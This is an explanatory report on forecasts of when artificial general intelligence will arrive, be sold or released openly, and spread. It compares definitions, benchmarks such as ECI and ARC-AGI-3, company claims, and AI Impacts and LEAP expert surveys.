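# When artificial general intelligence will arrive, be sold as a service or released openly, and spread

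## What these forecasts predict, from first system to wide use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, such as writing software, drafting contracts or planning research. There is no agreed test for it, so each forecaster chooses one. Most forecasts give a single date, which can refer to when AGI is first built, when customers can use it, or when it is widely used. A company may have AGI internally well before small firms can pay to use it, and factories may take longer still to reorganise around it.

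### Models, weights and agents

Most current forecasts are based on large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text piece by piece. Training sets a model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer's computers give the model a passage with the next word hidden, measure how far its prediction is from the right answer, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Later stages of training use problems with checkable answers and adjust the weights to make whatever led to a correct answer more likely.

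Once a model is trained, the developer can run it to produce output, which is called inference. Training a leading model is a very large one-time expense, while each inference request adds a small one. Whoever holds the finished weights can run as many copies at once as their chips allow, so forecasts about the first AGI also raise questions about its price and how many copies will run.

An AI agent is a model run in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, carries out the actions its output specifies (running code, opening a web page, editing a file), feeds back the results and repeats until the task is finished. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, that Epoch's researchers gave a model named GLM 5.3 published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to find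 the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each and without human input. Much cognitive work consists of long sequences of steps like this, so forecasts of AGI usually concern agents rather than programs that answer one question at a time.

Developers can release a model in two ways. With a service release, the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, on its own computers and sells use of the model over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, raise the price or switch the model off. With an open-weights release, such as GLM 5.3, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it, including to remove safeguards. Running a large model still requires expensive chips. Open weights alone also do not make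 a model open source in the strict sense, which requires the code, information about the training data and the freedom to use, study, change and share the whole.

### The chain of dates

Seven dates lie between the first AGI and its everyday use.

| Date | What has happened by then |
|---|---|
| First system | A laboratory has a trained model with the required ability, and perhaps only its staff know |
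| Announcement | The laboratory tells the public, usually with test results |
| Selected access | Chosen customers can use the model |
| General sale | Anyone who pays can use it over the internet |
| Open weights | Anyone can download a model of that ability, from the same developer or another |
| Cheap use | The price has fallen far enough for routine work |
| Wide use | Firms and households rely on it for much of the work it can do |

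Each date is the one before it plus a lag. The date of general sale, for example, is the date of the first system plus the lags to announcement, then to selected access, then to access for everyone else. The order of the later dates can vary, because the price may fall steeply before any comparable weights are available, or a developer may publish weights on the first day. Each date refers to a level of ability rather than a single product, so the downloadable model that reaches a given level may come from a different company, in a different country, than the first model to reach it.

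Outsiders cannot easily tell when a laboratory first has an AGI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR found there, with training runs that ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The oldest had existed for at least three months when METR published on 5 November. METR had unusual access, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If a laboratory had an AGI, the public might not learn of it until the laboratory announced it months later.

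Lags further along the chain vary widely, and some models are never released. The lag is zero when a company opens a model to all customers on the day it first describes it. Google took longer with Gemini 4 Argon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the announcement and test results in *AI #188*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, without having access to the model, and could not report its release until *AI #190*, two issues later. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which Mowshowitz attributes to failures of alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developer intends. Customers later got a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so they may have waited only a matter of weeks for that level of ability.

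Weaker AI is already widely used. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Stewart, 2026) reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. An AGI would reach people who already have accounts, payment arrangements and some habit of handing work to a machine. That should shorten the later lags, but it is unclear by how much, because using a chatbot every day is a much smaller change than reorganizing a firm's work around one.

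### Reading a probability forecast

A careful forecast is a probability distribution over many possible dates. Suppose a forecaster gives the first laboratory AGI a 25% chance of existing by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2033, 75% by the end of 2045 and 85% by the end of 2100. The remaining 15% covers later dates and the possibility that it never comes. Her median is 2033, which means she thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist by the end of that year, though she may give only a few per cent to its arriving in 2033 itself. The middle half of her probability lies between her 25% and 75% points, 2029 and 2045. The first is four years before the median and the second is twelve years after it. This kind of asymmetry is common when a forecaster can imagine more ways for a project to run late than to run early.

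Many published forecasts are conditional, meaning that they apply only if some assumption holds. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a long international halt to AI development. She gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2033 if there is no halt, and a 10% chance if there is one. Her overall probability is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Quoting the 60% without its condition overstates how likely she thinks AGI is by that date.

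Adding a typical lag to a median forecast of the first system doesn't give the median date of public sale if the system might never be sold. If she thinks that, whatever the year, a laboratory with an AGI has a 70% chance of putting it on general sale within a year and would otherwise never sell it, the typical lag is under a year, but her median for general sale is much later than 2034. By the end of 2034, the chance of sale is only about 70% of 50%, or 35%. For it to reach 50%, the chance that the system exists must pass 71%, which happens around 2043 if her probability rises evenly between 2033 and 2045. The 30% chance that the system is never sold therefore delays the median by about a decade.

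A survey's median forecast is the middle answer among many people, so it may not be any one person's settled view. The spread around it may reflect disagreement between them rather than each person's uncertainty. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues give an example in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for RAND, an American policy research organisation. In 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

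It also matters when forecasters were asked. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before several of that year's strongest models came out.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Anyone forecasting AGI from past progress needs a measure of that progress, and single tests wear out. Once the leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark (a standard set of problems with a scoring rule), it can no longer rank them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. Models that have taken both an older, easier benchmark and a newer, harder one tie the two together, so the statistics can place every benchmark and every model on the same line. The expected score of a model on a benchmark follows an S-shaped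 curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful. No score marks AGI, so a forecaster who wants to use the index to predict when AGI will arrive has to argue separately for a threshold.

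On Epoch AI's fitted line, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. A straight line from o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026, rises by nearly 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026, higher than the roughly 168 that 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have given. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point, although Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it.

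How much a rising index reveals about AGI is disputed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method, acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies capability. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index would understate the gap between open and closed models. More broadly, Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, that forecasts built on them overstate the length of task AI can complete in real research, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show this overstatement growing. His objection applies mainly to using the index to predict performance on actual work. The index can still show whether models are improving faster or slower than before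 on the kinds of problem it contains.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues use three stages, a coarser division than the seven dates, which can help readers work out what a given forecaster means. The first, "capability existence", is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second, "operational deployment", is when widely used products or workflows include the ability, before broad effects on society appear. The third, "societal transformation onset", is when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. The review synthesises other people's work and contributes this framework more than new data. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it.

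The first stage in the chain of dates is capability existence, when the first system exists. General sale or open weights make the second stage, deployment, possible, but a model has not reached that stage while few firms have built it into their work. Some effects could come before deployment, since a system that is very good at breaking into computers could matter to national security before it has any customers. The review therefore ties safety measures to capability and lets labour and education policy follow observed economic change.

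The gaps between the stages could be long. When American factories took up electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with software, which the internet can deliver almost at once, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. They add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But the ChatGPT figure measures how quickly people tried the product, not how quickly it raised productivity, so it is weak evidence of how long offices and factories will need to reorganise.

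Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Even within one survey, the date depends heavily on what is being forecast. AI researchers asked in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Clearer definitions would remove only some of the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions.

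## What would count as artificial general intelligence

AGI was once a term for technical papers, and Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that its meaning has since shifted. Current definitions differ in how well a system must perform and what other conditions must be met. Some require a robot, some limit the cost, and one requires that customers can buy the system. These conditions determine whether a forecast is about when AGI will arise, when it will be sold or openly released, or when it will spread.

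### Metaculus's two checklists

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. Two of its questions supply many of the AGI dates that people quote, and each works as a checklist. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). To count as "weakly general AI", one system must be able to:

- pass a typed Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award;
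- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with everyday knowledge;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, using only the picture and the standard controls.

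The harder question concerns the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists the criteria in full. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robot hardware;
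- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large academic question set, and average at least 90%;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, counting only its top answer to each.

Both questions require a single unified system, not a collection of specialised programs behind one interface. The harder question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it could pass, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it qualifies. The date used is the day a talk, paper or press release first describes the system publicly. An AGI would therefore count even if the laboratory that announced it never sold it, but not if the laboratory kept it secret.

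80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, finds the harder checklist both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the model car task could keep AI from passing long after it can do remote office work. But nothing on the list involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### Every task and every occupation

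*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both milestones include physical work but exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Requiring machines to be cheaper than people makes both milestones harder to reach.

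Neither milestone requires anyone to use the machines. The survey's wording for both includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and its definition of FAOL adds that machines "could be built" for any occupation. Under a literal reading, FAOL could arrive before anyone had built the machines, let alone sold them. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, contradict the survey's text by describing FAOL as an estimate that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

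Their description may still match what some respondents had in mind. Respondents put FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI, which is strange, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and estimated when adoption would happen. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the FAOL question had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about those cases may have made them more cautious. With so many possible explanations, the FAOL date is poor evidence about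 deployment.

The abbreviation HLMI has also had more than one definition. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for "human-level machine intelligence", which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This definition set no limit on cost and allowed many separate machines to share the work. It is much easier to meet than the 2023 definition, so a change in the HLMI date between the two surveys would not show that researchers had changed their minds.

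### Professional and cognitive work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose definition of artificial general intelligence leaves out physical work. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Panellists forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, so the date depends on their opinion and could lag behind the evidence. A footnote in the institute's summary instead requires "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so it matters which wording a quoted date is based on.

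OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It doesn't specify a price for these systems or the percentile of human performance they must exceed. It also leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether manual labour counts. If manual labour counts, a system that works only on a computer might not qualify, however capable it is.

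"Levels of AGI", a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades how broad a system's abilities are separately from how good they are, instead of setting a single threshold. Performance runs from "emerging" through "competent", which means at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman". A chess program can therefore be superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot is general but weak. The framework covers cognitive tasks and rates what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

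The AGI Score compares an AI with a well-educated adult. It follows a theory of human intelligence that divides cognition into broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Testers give the AI tasks adapted from human cognitive tests for ten of these abilities, then add up the results to get a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. When the score was introduced in 2025, leading models could do only about half of the tasks, many of which people find easy.

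Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He is also a director of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays on AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). This is a much higher standard, because it includes what exceptional people can do, such as coming up with general relativity.

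The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower milestones on the way to very powerful AI. An automated coder (AC) is a coding AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder need not be an AGI, because it could exist while AI was still poor at law or medicine, but TED-AI would exceed most definitions of AGI. A company could reach each of these milestones in secret.

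| Definition | Physical work | Price limit | Public release | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | No | None | Public description only | No |
| General AI system | Yes, a model car | None | Public description only | No |
| HLMI and FAOL | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | No |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Five times human labour | Yes, on sale | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | None | No | No |
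| Levels of AGI, AGI Score, minimal AGI | No | None | No | No |
| AC, SAR, TED-AI | No | None stated | No | No |

None of these definitions requires wide use, so a forecast based on any of them leaves out the time that adoption takes.

### How the systems of late 2026 measure up

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the most complete set of published results. Stronger models have followed, but Astra's results show roughly where the gaps are.

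AI is closest to meeting the definition of weakly general AI. In February 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met three of the four requirements, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. A summary of a social media post is weak evidence, and the rules require a single system to meet all four requirements, while Mollick cited three different systems. Newer models can presumably do what these older ones did, so the remaining requirement is the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

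The evidence on the Atari item is indirect. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's experiment in which Astra finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, for $571 at list prices. The enthusiast's software paused the game while the model worked out each move, and gave it the player's position as well as screenshots. The Atari item allows only the picture and ordinary controls, so the experiment does not show that Astra would pass, though it may well be able to.

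Astra is further from being a "general AI system":

- For the Turing test, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites only evidence from earlier GPT models, and this checklist requires a longer and more hostile version than the usual one.
- The model car is the largest obstacle. The society lists evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, all of which take place on a computer.
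- The academic questions should be within reach of a model that scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. One weak subject would still be enough to fail, because the minimum of 75% applies to each.
- The programming problems should also be within reach, since they are at the level of a job interview.

Astra meets LEAP's requirement of commercial availability but almost certainly fails its performance requirement, which is to beat a professional in the top tenth at 90% of the tasks in every desk job. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't directly compare Astra with top professionals, who would also fail some of the tasks, and nobody has tested every occupation. Even so, a system with these scores seems unlikely to meet the requirement.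 LEAP's cost limit can only be checked job by job.

### ARC-AGI-3

Apart from the Atari game, these criteria hardly test how quickly a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to measure this. An AI agent has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions, infer their rules and goals, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). François Chollet, the researcher behind the test, said at its launch in spring 2026 that the top models scored below 1%. The foundation presented the benchmark as a warning system for AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

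ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the test with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, only the notes the model saves carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, $19,000 compared with $26,000.

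OpenAI had argued for such settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). With them, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models from different companies. But most definitions of AGI apply to a whole system, including the software around the model, so the 99.9% is fair evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do.

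*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize nonetheless said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Their caution is reasonable because a game has fixed rules and a clear ending, which much professional work lacks. A high score therefore removes one objection to calling a system an AGI but doesn't settle the matter.

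### Claims that AGI already exists

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society notes that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Huang had already made the claim by the spring, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so the September results cannot have been his original reason for it. OpenAI itself made no official declaration, as Bauschard (2026) observes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*

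The claims became bolder in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most cases. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* reports that he offered no specific evidence. Elon Musk said on 22 November that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he did not name a model, though he had praised a new mathematical proof the day before.

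These statements have a serious case behind them. Human-level intelligence need not mean beating every specialist, and no person could meet LEAP's definition, because nobody is among the top tenth of lawyers, programmers and translators at once. A single model can now write software, operate a computer, solve research-level mathematics problems and learn new games in fewer moves than most people, and the best systems also contribute to original research. Nobody would doubt that a person with this range of abilities had general intelligence. The proof that Musk praised is an example of such research. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The original version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language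 that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and that the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not yet recognised it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Other users replied that the teenager had 17 years of experience to draw on, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's examples show that AI has not reached HLMI. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AGI exists, because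 most definitions of AGI leave out physical work.

Failures at ordinary computer work are a better reply, because most definitions do cover that kind of work. Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the research agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results. The most impressive achievements also come from different systems, so together they do not show that any one system is general. OpenAI credited its proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous mathematical question, to an unreleased model more capable than Astra.

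Legg told the Financial Times in September that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved, even though his definition, minimal AGI, is one of the more lenient ones. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, although the institute's directors expect those gaps to close soon. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, responded to Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up. They would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

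The claim is therefore defensible if AGI means broad ability at about the level of a typical adult, with some surprising weaknesses allowed. It fails under LEAP's definition and the survey's definition of HLMI. OpenAI's definition is harder to apply because nobody has measured AI against people across most economically valuable work. Bauschard concludes that the public evidence does not yet show that AI outperforms people across that range of work.

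### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's definition once had large financial consequences. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) describes an "AGI clause" in their contract, under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration.

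They removed the clause in April 2026. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider, as long as its products launch first on Azure, Microsoft's own service. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. That share remains at 20%, a person familiar with the matter told The Irish Times. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that the companies had revised the partnership again, but the main change it described, the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights, was already part of the April agreement.

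Microsoft keeps its licence whether or not OpenAI says it has built an AGI. Brockman could therefore say in September that AGI had arrived without putting Microsoft's access at risk. An official declaration also would not by itself change when or from whom customers could buy the system.

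## What experts, crowds and company leaders predict

Many of the best-known dates for AGI are people's predictions, which vary widely. In December 2024, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave 2050 as the date for a commercial system that beats strong professionals at desk work. Later that year Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029. Some of this spread comes from different definitions, and the rest from who was asked, when, and how the question was worded.

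### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, the project sent the 2023 survey to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about the dangers of AI would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts also paid people to take part. Replies came from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted.

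AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two question formats about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Some respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimate the chance that HLMI will exist after a given number of years, such as 20. Each person's answers provide a few points on a curve that shows how the probability rises over time.

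To fill in the rest of the curve, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a common choice for modelling waiting times, to each person's answers. Its density t years after the survey is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that helps make the total probability 100%. The fitting program searches for the k and θ whose curve comes closest to the person's answers. If someone expects a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 58, then k = 2 and θ = 15 fit almost exactly.

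AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fitted 1,714 of these curves for HLMI and averaged them. The average curve reached 50% in 2047, which is not the same as the middle respondent's best guess. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 30%, 20% and 15%. The average is 50%, although three of them think HLMI is unlikely by then. The gamma curve also always rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never exist.

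### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 round only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main figures. For each round, the table shows the year in which the average probability of HLMI and of the full automation of labour (FAOL) reached 50%.

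| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The predicted HLMI date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two conferences to six venues in 2023, so the samples are not identical.

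The researchers were more uncertain than a single year suggests. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the average forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance of taking more than 23 years. It gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving by 2037. AI Impacts also found that individual researchers disagreed widely, which the average doesn't show.

People who reply to the surveys may differ from those who don't. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date. The 2024 survey had a response rate of 10%, and Portfolio reports that its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds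 people to invite.

The 2024 answers are also old. Respondents gave them about three months after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, at the start of the faster progress that Epoch AI has measured since, and before they had seen the systems of 2025 or 2026. So although the 2042 date is the latest in the series, it is poor evidence of what the same researchers would say now.

### How wording changes the answer

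High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns every task and full automation of labor (FAOL) every occupation, so their predicted dates should be close together. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, describes the 2023 results as full of contradictions, and the gap between these dates is the plainest example. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the people who answered them.

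People also tend to give later dates overall when asked how likely the event is by a given year than when asked to name a year. One plausible reason is that people picture the event happening when they name a year, but find it easy to give a low number when asked for the chance within 20 years. AI Impacts asks both versions of the question and combines the answers, so its published date depends partly on how it combines them.

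How the answers are combined can also move the date by decades. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave full automation a 10% chance in 50 years, a 50% chance in 100 and a 90% chance in 200. Averaging the respondents' probability curves instead puts the 50% point about 120 years away. The round figures of 50, 100 and 200 suggest that many respondents had only a rough idea of the timescale.

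People can also give similar dates for very different things. In the separate 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, 296 researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Respondents to the 2016 survey had given a date of 2061 under a much more demanding definition. Since two nearly equivalent milestones also drew dates more than half a century apart, respondents don't seem to work out a date from the exact definition in front of them.

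Tom Adamczewski's AI Impacts reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, addresses the problem by combining the answers about tasks and occupations. It gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting two points like these instead of a single median year. This range shows the uncertainty better than either headline date. However, combining the answers doesn't resolve the contradiction between them, and a figure that includes every physical job may tell readers little if they care mainly about cognitive work.

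Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, so any bias from the wording should affect each round similarly. The 19-year shift in the HLMI date, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round, is therefore good evidence that researchers' expectations have moved a long way, though not that they are now right. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

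### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute set it up to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who have answered earlier forecasting questions with unusual accuracy.

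In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for two things. One was the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. The other was the year in which this will happen, if it does. The question used the 90th-percentile standard, not the stricter one in the summary's footnote. The median expert gave an 80% probability. For the year, the experts' median forecast was:

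- a 25% chance by 2039;
- a 50% chance by 2050;
- a 75% chance by 2065.

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

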